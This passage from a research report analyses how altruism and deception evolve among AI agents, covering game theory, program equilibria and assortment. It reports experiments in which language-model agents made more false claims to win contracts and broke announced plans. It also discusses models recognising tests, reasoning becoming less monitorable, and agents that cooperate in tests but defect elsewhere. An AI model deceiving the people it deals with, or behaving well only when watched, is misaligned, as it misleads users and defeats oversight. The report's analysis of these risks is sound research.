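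The result does not guarantee that a stable population exists. That depends on what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception, which is the lowest ratio, across levels, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving a level-1 agent. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is stable if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is no larger than this cost. If the gain is larger, no population is stable.

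In the donation game, the gain from successful deception is 1. Suppose that level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 0.6 and deceives half the time, and level 3 lowers it by 0.8 and deceives nine times in ten (own arithmetic). Dividing each payoff loss by its success rate gives 1.2 for level 2 and 0.89 for level 3. Cooperation is unstable because the level-3 ratio is below the gain. A level-3 newcomer that defects when its deception succeeds and cooperates when it fails earns 2 + 0.9 − 0.8 = 2.1, more than the residents' 2. If level 3 lowered the payoff by 1.0, the newcomer would earn only 1.9 and cooperation would be stable.

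All agents in the stable population have level 1, since sophistication has no benefit where everyone cooperates. They are therefore easy to fool, and are safe only because fooling them would lower a selfish agent's payoff overall.

Detection is a much weaker defence against Heller and Mohlin's deceivers than against the imitators in the earlier calculation, because deceivers can tell when they have been caught. A caught imitator gets nothing, but a caught deceiver cooperates and still earns 2. A deceiver can invade if faking reduces its payoff by less than c(1 − q), whereas the limit for an imitator is c − qb. At q = 0.5, a deceiver can invade even if faking reduces its payoff by 0.4, but an imitator cannot invade even if faking does not reduce its payoff at all (own arithmetic).

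Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population cycles forever when deception takes little effort, but they leave the proof for later work. At times almost all agents would be naive and cooperate, and at other times agents of several levels would coexist and earn less.

Two changes to the model give different results:

- If agents that are not deceiving each other sometimes fail to see their partner's preferences, no population is stable in games like the prisoner's dilemma, however expensive deception is. The cause is the chain of doubts in the previous section, since the cooperators in the model also cooperate only with a partner that is certain to do so.
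- If preferences can depend on the partner's type, as in Herold and Kuzmics's model, a population can be stable at a higher level. Suppose that everyone has level 3 at a cost of 0.8 and earns 1.2 in total. An agent that dropped to level 1 would save 0.8, but residents would treat it as an outsider and defect, so it would earn at most 0. Deceivers would have to be better than level 3, which may cost too much. Such populations can sustain uncooperative behaviour as well.

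The model gives deceivers a great deal of power because Heller and Mohlin assume that every deceiver tells a different story, so a victim cannot learn from experience that a certain kind of story tends to be false. They expect cooperation to remain stable if deception is weaker. The assumption that agents of equal ability always see through each other is harder to accept for AI agents. Two copies of one language model have the same abilities, but that does not let one copy see the other's instructions.

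### Experiments with deceptive AI agents

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, tested whether AI agents become more deceptive when they revise their own strategies to win contracts. Two agents bid for a job, each with a private profile of its true costs, skills and delivery time. A third agent, the client, chooses between them based only on their statements. A fourth, the auditor, compares the statements with the profiles and counts false claims. OpenAI's GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor. Its judgments largely agreed with those of two human experts on a sample of 50 sessions.

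The experiment used 50 scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000, but neither of the two bidders can honestly promise to meet both terms. One would build it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

After bidding, an agent learned whether it had won, considered what it could have done better, and rewrote its instructions once. The table gives results for agents whose instructions did not mention deception. The last two columns show the share of an agent's turns that contained a false claim.

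| Model | Wins before | Wins after | False turns before | False turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |

All six models won more often and made more false claims after the rewrite. They already deceived often before it, making at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of sessions.

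The size of the improvement is uncertain. The client was told to name a winner, yet the two bidders' starting win rates add up to between 4 and 12 percent. Some of the later gains may come from the client naming a winner more often, and not from agents beating their rivals. The starting figures are also identical to those for single-message bids. With one message per session, the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of turns with one, but for Qwen they are 88 and 52 percent.

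In a smaller experiment with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues allowed the agents to deceive and compared different kinds of advice given before the rewrite. When advised to win without lying, Gemini won every contract, but about 40 percent of its turns still contained a false claim. Agents also applied strategies from one scenario to nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won in all nine after advice to deceive, but Qwen won in only two thirds after advice to be honest. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers more easily because an honest pitch depends on the details of the job.

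They also call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. The experiment does not test this, because it has no population in which types spread or disappear and no honest newcomers trying to enter. It shows what agents learn when f and q are both close to zero. Bidders face no penalty for false promises, and the client never finds out whether the winner delivered.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that could deceive one another in a longer game. Twenty agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini each managed industry and military forces for up to 40 turns while drawing down a shared natural resource. If the resource ran out, everyone lost. Each agent could attack its neighbours and take their industry. In some versions of the game, agents announced whom they would attack next, if anyone, and the researchers compared each announcement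 with what the agent then did.

Without permission to lie, 44 percent of announcements turned out to be false, compared with 65 percent with permission. Most of the false announcements were threats that the agent either did not carry out or carried out against a different target. Promising peace and then attacking, the behaviour closest to posing as an altruist, made up only 0.4 to 2 percent of all announcements. Because this is a share of all announcements, it does not show how often agents broke a promise of peace.

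Any mismatch counted as a lie, even if an agent had changed its mind after seeing the new state of the game. The agents did not revise their strategies between games, and no type spread at another's expense. The experiment therefore measures how often one model misstates its plans, but does not test whether selection favours doing so.

When agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been, the rate of false announcements hardly changed, but agents broke fewer promises of peace. The share of games in which the resource ran out also fell from 13 percent to zero. Announcements seemed to help groups survive even though many were false. The resource ran out in 7 percent of games with announcements and 40 percent of games without them. However, fewer individual agents survived when announcements were allowed, and attacks did not decline.

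### What tests reveal about an agent's objective

Testing agents before dealing with them may not expose selfish agents that imitate altruists, because the two act alike whenever cooperating serves the selfish agent's interest. If an agent expects evaluators to reject it for defecting, cooperating is its best choice whatever its objective. The test then distinguishes them only if the selfish agent does not recognise it as a test.

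AI models sometimes recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test 2 percent of the time before a training run and 20.6 percent of the time after it. They also found evidence that this awareness makes models less likely to act covertly, so models may behave well in tests partly because they recognise them.

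A simple example shows how this could weaken a test (own arithmetic). Suppose evaluators catch a selfish agent nine times in ten when it does not recognise the test, and never when it does. They then catch selfish agents 88 percent of the time if those agents recognise 2 percent of tests, and 71 percent of the time if the agents recognise 20.6 percent. If one agent in ten is selfish and every altruist passes, the selfish share among agents that pass rises from 1.3 to 3.1 percent.

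Repeating the test helps only if recognition is a matter of chance each time. Three tests would then catch 98 percent of selfish agents even at the higher rate. But if a fifth of selfish agents recognise every test, no number of tests will catch them. We can't tell from the reported figures which case is closer to the truth, because they count mentions of a test, not changes in behaviour. A model could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

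Written reasoning may reveal a difference in objectives that behaviour does not show. An agent that cooperates because it cares about its partner and one that cooperates to pass the test may give different reasons. In September 2026, however, OpenAI stated that the written reasoning of its newest model had become less monitorable, meaning that misbehaviour was harder to detect by reading it. Measurements of test awareness rely on the same reasoning, so if a less monitorable model mentioned tests less often, evaluators could not tell whether it recognised fewer tests or wrote about them less.

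Asking an agent whether it is being deceptive is not a reliable substitute for using an auditor. Ying and colleagues had agents judge whether their own statements were deceptive and compared the answers with the auditor's. Agents that had received no advice, or advice to be honest, identified all of their false statements. After advice to deceive, Gemini identified only 67 percent of its false statements and Qwen only 70 percent.

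## Agents that can read each other's code or instructions

A selfish agent can pass as an altruist when its partners can judge it only by its words and past behaviour. Software can offer stronger evidence because partners can read the text that determines its behaviour. If an agent's whole strategy is a short program that partners can read before they act, a selfish agent would find it much harder to pretend to be altruistic.

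### Games between programs

In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's source code as input and produces an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues recount the history of the idea in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). J. V. Howard (1988) and R. Preston McAfee separately described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium". In 2010, Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem, showing that a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria.

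Barasz and colleagues call the copy-matching program CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In the donation game, two CliqueBots earn 2 each. If one player submits any other program, CliqueBot defects and that player earns at most 0, so neither player gains by switching. In the ordinary donation game, a player who switches to defection still receives the partner's cooperation, but here switching programs makes the partner defect.

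CliqueBot is also evolutionarily stable in the strict sense, because residents earn 2 from each other and every other program earns at most 0 from them. But exact matching can protect any other established behaviour equally well, as Herold and Kuzmics's discriminating agents can.

CliqueBot is vulnerable because it matches text rather than behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls this equilibrium "highly fragile", because adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to end cooperation. If a developer releases a tidier version of CliqueBot and 1 percent of users install it, the new version earns 0.02 on average and the old one 1.98, so the new version dies out. If 60 percent install it at once, it earns 1.2 to the old version's 0.8 and takes over (own arithmetic). Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war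 between incompatible cliques. A developer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but somebody would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

A program could instead run the other program to find out what it will do. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and the process never ends. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a solution in which each program sometimes acts without simulating. For example, a program might cooperate outright 5 percent of the time and otherwise simulate its partner and copy the result. Two such programs always cooperate, after about 20 nested runs on average.

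Random simulation also deals with the partly cooperative newcomer that troubled conditional altruists earlier. A newcomer that cooperates six times in ten receives cooperation 62 percent of the time and earns 1.26, while residents earn 2. A newcomer that always defects earns 0.15 (own arithmetic). This works only if the newcomer cannot tell a simulation from the real interaction, since otherwise it could cooperate only when simulated.

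### Cooperation by proof

A program can also reason about its partner's code without running it. Barasz and colleagues' FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The proof starts from the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can express facts about programs if each program is encoded as a number. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

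Two FairBots seem to face a deadlock, since each must prove something about a program that is waiting to prove something about it. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they cooperate. The argument concerns the statement "both FairBots cooperate":

1. Suppose that a proof of the statement exists. Each FairBot would then find the proof it needs and cooperate, so the statement would be true.
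2. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the axioms can reproduce it. They therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
3. Löb's theorem says that whenever the axioms prove this about a statement, they also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof that both FairBots cooperate therefore exists. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The second step is not trivial, because the axioms cannot prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it has a proof. Proving this for a false statement such as 0 = 1 would amount to proving that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that the axioms cannot prove this if they are consistent.

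The same argument does not lead two FairBots to defect, because FairBot defects when it fails to find a proof of cooperation, not when it finds a proof of defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses CupodBot, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same reasoning with the two actions exchanged, even though their default is to cooperate. When CupodBot meets FairBot, CupodBot cooperates and FairBot defects.

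Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some versions that use different axioms. It also cooperates with programs that apply a different test. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several programs that cooperate with themselves, including one that looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply its partner's. Duclaux and colleagues show that this program and FairBot cooperate with each other.

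The original FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. A practical version must limit the length of the proofs it searches, and two copies of it cooperate once that limit is large enough. Nobody has worked out a useful figure for how large it must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues verified what such programs do using software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. They did not run the programs, because the proof searches would take impractically long.

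### Programs that exploit unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take that extra payoff. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate with it and that its partner would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it.

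The table gives the payoff of the program in each row when it meets the program in each column (own arithmetic).

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Full transparency therefore protects conditional cooperators but leaves unconditional ones open to exploitation. FairBot and PrudentBot earn 2 from each other and never less than 0. CooperateBot loses 1 to every program in the table except FairBot and its own copies. Publishing its code does not help it, because partners can see from the code that they can defect without consequences.

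PrudentBots partly solve the problem of drift. CooperateBots can drift into a population of FairBots, just as unconditional altruists can drift into a population of conditional ones. A CooperateBot among PrudentBots earns −1 and dies out. FairBots can still replace PrudentBots by chance, because the two earn the same when no unconditional cooperators are present. If a few CooperateBots then arrive, selection favours PrudentBots, which earn 3 from each CooperateBot while FairBots earn 2 (own arithmetic).

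PrudentBot is not an altruist. It defects against CooperateBot, which an agent with an altruism weight above 1/3 would not do. A user who cared only about his own earnings would choose PrudentBot over DefectBot in a population of FairBots and PrudentBots, because PrudentBot earns 2 and DefectBot earns 0. Transparency can therefore sustain cooperative behaviour without favouring agents that care about their partners.

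Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting CooperateBot, which always cooperates, with the example of a person who has a cold. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it doesn't, so it is formally an unconditional cooperator. Nobody thinks the person should repay the virus by infecting friends. The argument is persuasive for a virus, which doesn't predict what its host will do and whose welfare few people value. It is weaker when the unconditional cooperator is an assistant acting for another person, because defecting then reduces that person's payoff by 3 and the pair's total from 4 to 2. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that if a player cared enough about the other party, the payoffs would change and the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma.

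PrudentBot's second condition is also hard to check in practice. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search for a proof of DefectBot's cooperation fails, which requires assuming that FairBot's axioms are consistent. Barasz and colleagues let PrudentBot use a stronger set of axioms for this check. Duclaux and colleagues studied a version that must find both proofs within a fixed length. When it plays a copy of itself or FairBot, both players cooperate if there is a short enough proof that a search has failed, and both defect otherwise. Whether such a proof exists is an unsolved question.

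No program does best against every possible partner. Barasz and colleagues illustrate this with TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with DefectBot. TrollBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot. They don't expect such programs to arise naturally, but a developer could write one deliberately. They also say their results don't yet imply that intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, mainly because they assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code and very long computations.

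### How much transparency cooperation needs

Agents usually know something about each other, but not everything. One may be able to question another without examining its internals, or may know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its partner instead of the partner's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program in a fixed list. A *transparency map* determines which belief the partner receives for each program a player might submit. Transparency is full if the map always puts all the probability on the program the player submitted, and absent if the belief is the same whatever the player submits.

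A program in this framework works out whether it would cooperate with each of its possible partners. It then adds up the probabilities of the partners it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches its *caution level*. Suppose a version of FairBot assigns probability 0.7 to its partner being FairBot and 0.3 to its being DefectBot. It cooperates at a caution level of 0.6 and defects at 0.8. With incomplete information, FairBot can therefore be exploited, since at 0.6 it cooperates even if its partner is DefectBot.

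Two of their theorems limit what partial transparency can achieve. Under the first, every equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so mutual defection always remains a possible outcome of the donation game.

The second concerns *undetectable deviations*. A player has these if it can replace any program it might submit with one that looks the same to its partner but takes whatever action the player wants. If both players can do this, the equilibria in which neither randomises have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game, which for the donation game means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a partner that observes only how a program behaves in tests. The program can cooperate on every test and defect elsewhere, so tests deter defection only if the program cannot distinguish them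 from real interactions. This formalises the problem of agents that recognise tests.

Duclaux and colleagues then measured how much transparency is needed for cooperation, using the payoffs of a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. They included eight programs, among them CooperateBot, DefectBot, a length-limited FairBot and CupodBot. In each simulation, programs met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common.

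With full transparency, all 1,000 random starting populations reached full cooperation. FairBot survived in every one but rarely took over the whole population. CooperateBot was present in 962 of them, usually with a program that copies what its partner would do to CooperateBot. CooperateBot can make up at most two thirds of the population in the cooperative equilibria. When the rest are FairBots, their minimum share of one third equals c/b, the threshold for conditional altruists with perfect detection.

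To model partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues used two kinds of map. One makes programs that behave similarly easy to confuse, and the other does the same for programs with similar code. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the partner's identity that an agent's information removes. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation became an equilibrium. The last column, calculated for this report, converts the behaviour-based figures into the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the same uncertainty.

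| Caution level | Transparency needed, similar behaviour | Transparency needed, similar code | Candidates left out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above these levels. Below them, most ended in mutual defection, and the rest cycled with about 20 percent mutual cooperation. Programs with a caution level of 1 cooperate only when they are certain, so they need full transparency. They resemble the agents in Dekel and colleagues' model, whose cooperation collapses at any visibility below 1.

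The low thresholds at moderate caution are encouraging for conditional altruists, but they depend on the fixed list of programs. No program that looks like FairBot but defects can enter during the simulation, and that is the threat in the theorem on undetectable deviations. All programs share one caution level, so the results do not show which level selection would favour. The thresholds also assume one answer to the unsolved question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but cooperative equilibria appear and vanish again at lower transparency. Duclaux and colleagues do not prove that more transparency always makes more outcomes possible.

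Mutual transparency can also help agents collude against the people they serve, so Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control how much agents can learn about each other.

### Language models that read and write strategies

FairBot's proof searches are impractical, but a language model can read a program and estimate what it will do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well models do this and what code they write when other models can read it.

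The SPARC benchmark contains 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model reads a program's code and predicts whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. To prevent models from relying on descriptive names, the researchers also tested them on versions without comments or original class names, and on versions with nearly all names replaced by meaningless strings. The table shows the accuracy of some of the models, which were told to reason step by step where that was an option.

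| Model | Original code | Comments and class names removed | Nearly all names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Models were less accurate on programs that act partly at random. Asking them to reason step by step helped considerably. For example, it raised Mistral Small's accuracy on the original code from 40 to 80 percent. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of the limits of current models.

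If a model had an 88 percent chance of catching a selfish partner, conditional altruists would need to make up only 38 percent of the population to keep selfish agents out (own arithmetic), but SPARC doesn't measure that chance. The correct answer to its question is the same for a program that cooperates with everyone and for one that would retaliate against a defector, so a good score doesn't show that a model can tell FairBot from CooperateBot. A program like PrudentBot would count as uncooperative, although it cooperates with other conditional cooperators. The people who wrote the library's strategies also had no reason to mislead a reader, whereas a selfish agent's developer would.

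In a second set of experiments, agents running on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten stages, and in each stage the programs played a ten-round game while having access to each other's code. Before writing its next program, an agent could look at its opponent's previous code and the results so far. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the agents one of three objectives:

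- selfish agents tried only to maximise their own score;
- cooperative agents tried to maximise their score without deceiving or exploiting their opponent;
- deceptive agents were free to mislead their opponent wherever that helped.

The cooperative agents are therefore not altruists with a positive altruism weight. They are selfish agents that rule out certain methods.

The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. Players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

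Agents with different objectives wrote recognisably different programs. In GPT-4o's classification, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's tactics and sometimes copied its code. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints with any frequency. Selfish agents did some of both. All three kinds tended to score best against cooperative agents, which suggests that cooperative agents were somewhat exploitable. The exploitation was moderate, however, and deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

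Agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. Agents still responded to each other by rewriting their own programs between stages. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler as agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In the Coin Game, the programs mostly grew more complex, and one deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move.

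Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to calculate which kind of agent would spread if users copied successful ones. In the Coin Game, selfish agents took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, and the starting mix determined which kind took over. They suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is simple to program.

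Readable code did not by itself protect cooperative agents, which disappeared in the Coin Game. Their success in the prisoner's dilemma is also hard to credit to transparency, because agents that meet for ten rounds can punish defection without reading any code, as tit-for-tat does. The calculation uses one model, with ten runs for each pairing, and includes no agents that use an outside check on what their opponent's code does.

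### What an AI agent can disclose

In the theory of program games, a neural network is another program. Duclaux and colleagues include model weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, among what a player could make transparent. But no one can currently read the weights of a large model and prove that it will cooperate, as FairBot would need to. Levine notes that even the engineers who design AI systems can often follow their thinking only by reading the text the systems write as they reason, and that newer models increasingly reason without writing anything down.

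Agents with access to each other's weights can still run some checks without understanding how the weights work. Two agents could use CliqueBot's test and confirm that they run identical weights with identical instructions, but a model update or a different user's instructions would break the match. An agent could also run a copy of its partner and see what it does, as simulation-based programs do. But many developers keep their models' weights private, and a copy that detects the simulation could act differently from the original.

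A system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, is easier to read. It can state a conditional rule, such as to cooperate only with assistants whose instructions contain the same rule. But the prompt does not fully determine the model's behaviour. In the contract experiment by Ying and colleagues, an agent advised to win without lying still made false claims. Even a reader who understands the prompt perfectly therefore cannot fully predict the agent's behaviour, which also depends on other influences, such as its user's later messages.

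A short strategy program combines the advantages of both. The language model writes the program, which then plays the game, so the partner does not need to understand the model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner stress that people can inspect and test such code, and sometimes formally verify it. This works for interactions with a few clear actions, like the donation game, but is much harder for open-ended negotiation, where no short program could specify every reply.

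If an assistant's prompt tells it to help every other party regardless of what they do, others who can read the prompt can easily exploit it. An assistant instructed to help only parties that cooperate gains from publishing its instructions, because partners learn that they will lose its cooperation if they defect.

These disclosures protect an agent only if the document it sees is the one its partner actually follows. FairBot's proof concerns the code it receives, so an agent that shows FairBot's code but runs DefectBot can exploit it. Such an agent is an imitator like those in the previous section, so if it loses no payoff by faking a document, residents keep it out only if they detect more than a third of such fakes. If no fakes can be detected, Duclaux and colleagues' theorem applies, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the donation game that does not rely on randomising.

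An agent that could replace its program after reading its partner's would do best to show its partner a conditionally cooperative program, wait for the partner to commit, and then switch to one that defects. Conditional cooperation therefore requires both programs to be fixed before either agent can act on what it reads.

Program games avoid both problems by assuming that whoever runs the game shows each program to the other and executes both unchanged. An online marketplace could do the same for AI agents if it ran both parties' agents itself. Each side would then have to trust the marketplace instead of the other agent. That may be easier, because the marketplace deals with many users and has a reputation to lose, but a marketplace that favoured one side could alter the documents it displayed. When an agent runs on its user's own computer, there is no such guarantee, and its published instructions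 are only another claim about how it will behave.

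## Who meets whom: assortment and partner choice

An agent that can read its partner's code can withhold cooperation from selfish partners. Altruism can also last among agents that know nothing about their partners, if altruists meet each other more often than they would by chance. In the first section's example, altruists met altruists in eight matches out of ten, and selfish agents met altruists in two out of ten. The assortment, s, is the difference between these two probabilities, here 0.6.

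### The threshold in the donation game

Suppose that an altruist's partner is an altruist with probability P, and a selfish agent's partner is an altruist with probability Q. Altruists then average 3P − 1 and selfish agents 3Q. Altruists earn more if 3(P − Q) is above 1, so s has to be above 1/3. For any values of b and c, the condition is

sb > c.

One simple way to get assortment is for each agent to meet its own kind with probability s and a random member of the population otherwise. The table shows the average payoffs I calculated for s = 0.4.

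| Altruists in the population | Altruist meets altruist | Selfish agent meets altruist | Altruists' average | Selfish agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.6% | 0.6% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 70.0% | 30.0% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 59.4% | 1.98 | 1.78 |

Altruists earn 0.2 more than selfish agents in every row, so they spread from any starting share, and selfish newcomers cannot spread once altruists have taken over. At s = 0.2, altruists earn 0.4 less than selfish agents in every mix and die out. These altruists cooperate unconditionally, whereas conditional altruists protect a population only once they are common.

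The threshold c/b also applied to conditional altruists, for the same reason. A selfish agent saves c in every match, so it does worse than an altruist only if it misses out on benefits worth more than c. Detection causes this loss because altruists defect against the selfish agents they detect, and assortment causes it because selfish agents meet fewer altruists.

Biologists call this condition Hamilton's rule, after a 1964 paper by Bill Hamilton. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) gives it as rb > c, where r is the genetic relatedness of the two individuals. Relatedness measures the assortment that arises within families. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) derives this assortment for siblings, assuming that each child takes its type from one of its parents at random and that parents pair up regardless of type. An altruist's sibling takes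 its type from the same parent half the time and is then also an altruist. Otherwise, the sibling is as likely to be an altruist as anyone else in the population. If altruists make up a share x of the population, an altruist's sibling is an altruist with probability 1/2 + x/2, and a selfish child's sibling is one with probability x/2. The difference, s, is 1/2. For half-siblings, s is 1/4. With b = 3 and c = 1, altruism therefore spreads between full siblings but not between half-siblings.

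Assortment can arise without genetic inheritance. Alger and Weibull find that if each child takes a parent's type with probability ρ and otherwise copies a random adult, s falls to ρ²/2, which is less than 1/3 when ρ is below about 0.82. They also consider schools that each teach their own business values. If graduates partner with a schoolmate with probability v and with a random graduate otherwise, s equals v.

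### What lasts when preferences are hidden

Alger and Weibull's main question, in work that appeared in the journal *Econometrica* in 2013, is which preferences last when nobody can see anyone else's but matching is assortative. They allow almost any objective as a rival. Write w(x, y) again for the payoff of an agent that does x when its partner does y. The objective that lasts is

(1 − κ) w(x, y) + κ w(x, x).

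The first part is the agent's own payoff, given what its partner does. The second is the payoff the agent would get if its partner acted as it does. Alger and Weibull call an agent with this objective *homo moralis* and κ (kappa) its degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule to act only as one could want everyone to act. The stable degree of morality is κ = s.

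The proof calculates what a rare newcomer earns. If residents do x and the newcomer's type does y, the newcomer meets its own kind with probability s and a resident otherwise, so it earns (1 − s) w(y, x) + s w(y, y). Residents with κ = s already choose the action that maximises this expression, so a newcomer can do no better than copy them. They therefore resist every type that would act differently, provided that their best action is unique. Conversely, if residents always settle on an action that does not maximise the expression, a newcomer committed to a better one can invade.

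In the donation game, cooperating changes the objective of homo moralis by κb − c, so with κ = s it cooperates exactly when Hamilton's rule holds. At s = 0.4, for instance, cooperating lowers its own payoff by 1, which has weight 0.6, and adds 2 to the payoff it would get if everyone did the same, which has weight 0.4. Its objective therefore rises by 0.2.

In the externality game, behaviour changes gradually with the degree of morality. When everyone has the stable degree of morality, each agent's effort is m/(2 − k(1 + s)). The results for m = 1 are as follows (own arithmetic).

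| Assortment s | Effort, k = 1/2 | Payoff, k = 1/2 | Use of the shared service, k = −1 | Payoff, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| 1/3 | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.120 |
| 2/3 | 0.857 | 0.490 | 0.273 | 0.124 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

The hidden selfish newcomer that spread under random matching no longer spreads at s = 1/3. It meets its own kind in a third of its matches and earns 0.465, while the residents earn 0.469.

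Assortment also improves the outcome in the shared service, where visibility had made things worse. Unlike a visible spiteful assistant, a hidden one cannot make its partners cut back, and under assortment it often meets others that also overuse the service. Assistants that hold back often meet others that hold back, so they benefit from restraint.

Alger and Weibull note that an agent in several kinds of interaction would develop a separate degree of morality for each, equal to the assortment in that interaction. The same person might be generous within a family and quite selfish in an anonymous market.

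### Whether plain altruists do as well

Akdeniz and colleagues argue that Alger and Weibull's result does not imply that selection under hidden preferences favours morality over altruism. It may seem to, because homo moralis does not care what its partner earns and, as Alger and Weibull emphasise, can behave very differently from an altruist. But in the donation game and the externality game, an altruist with weight α = s chooses the same action in equilibrium as homo moralis with κ = s, so the table above applies to both.

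The two can differ when it is wasteful for both partners to do the same thing. Suppose two agents face a job that one of them can do alone. If at least one does it, both receive 3, and each agent that does it loses 1. With s = 1/2, Homo moralis values doing the job at 2 (own arithmetic). It values leaving the job at only 1.5, even when its partner will do it, because nobody would receive anything if everyone left it. Residents of this type therefore always do the job and get 2 each.

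Suppose a few altruists with α = 1/2 arrive. If they all do the job, each would rather leave it to its partner. If they all leave it, half of their partners leave it too, and each would rather do it. They therefore have no equilibrium unless they randomise. Alger and Weibull's definition counts a type as stable if it earns more than the newcomers in every equilibrium, so a type counts as stable without any comparison of payoffs when there are no equilibria. Akdeniz and colleagues call this a loophole. Alger and Weibull had already mentioned it, describing such a type as stable by "walk over", and suggested restricting the rival preferences to a class for which equilibria always exist.

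Akdeniz and colleagues show that there are two ways to close the loophole by letting agents randomise, and neither leaves homo moralis with a distinct advantage:

- If homo moralis still judges each action by asking what would happen if everyone took it, altruists can invade. In the example, the altruists do the job five times in nine and earn 2.15 to the residents' 2. Once altruists have taken over, they do the job seven times in nine, and no newcomer can do better.
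- If homo moralis instead asks what would happen if everyone randomised as it does, nobody can invade it. But it then also does the job seven times in nine, exactly like the altruists.

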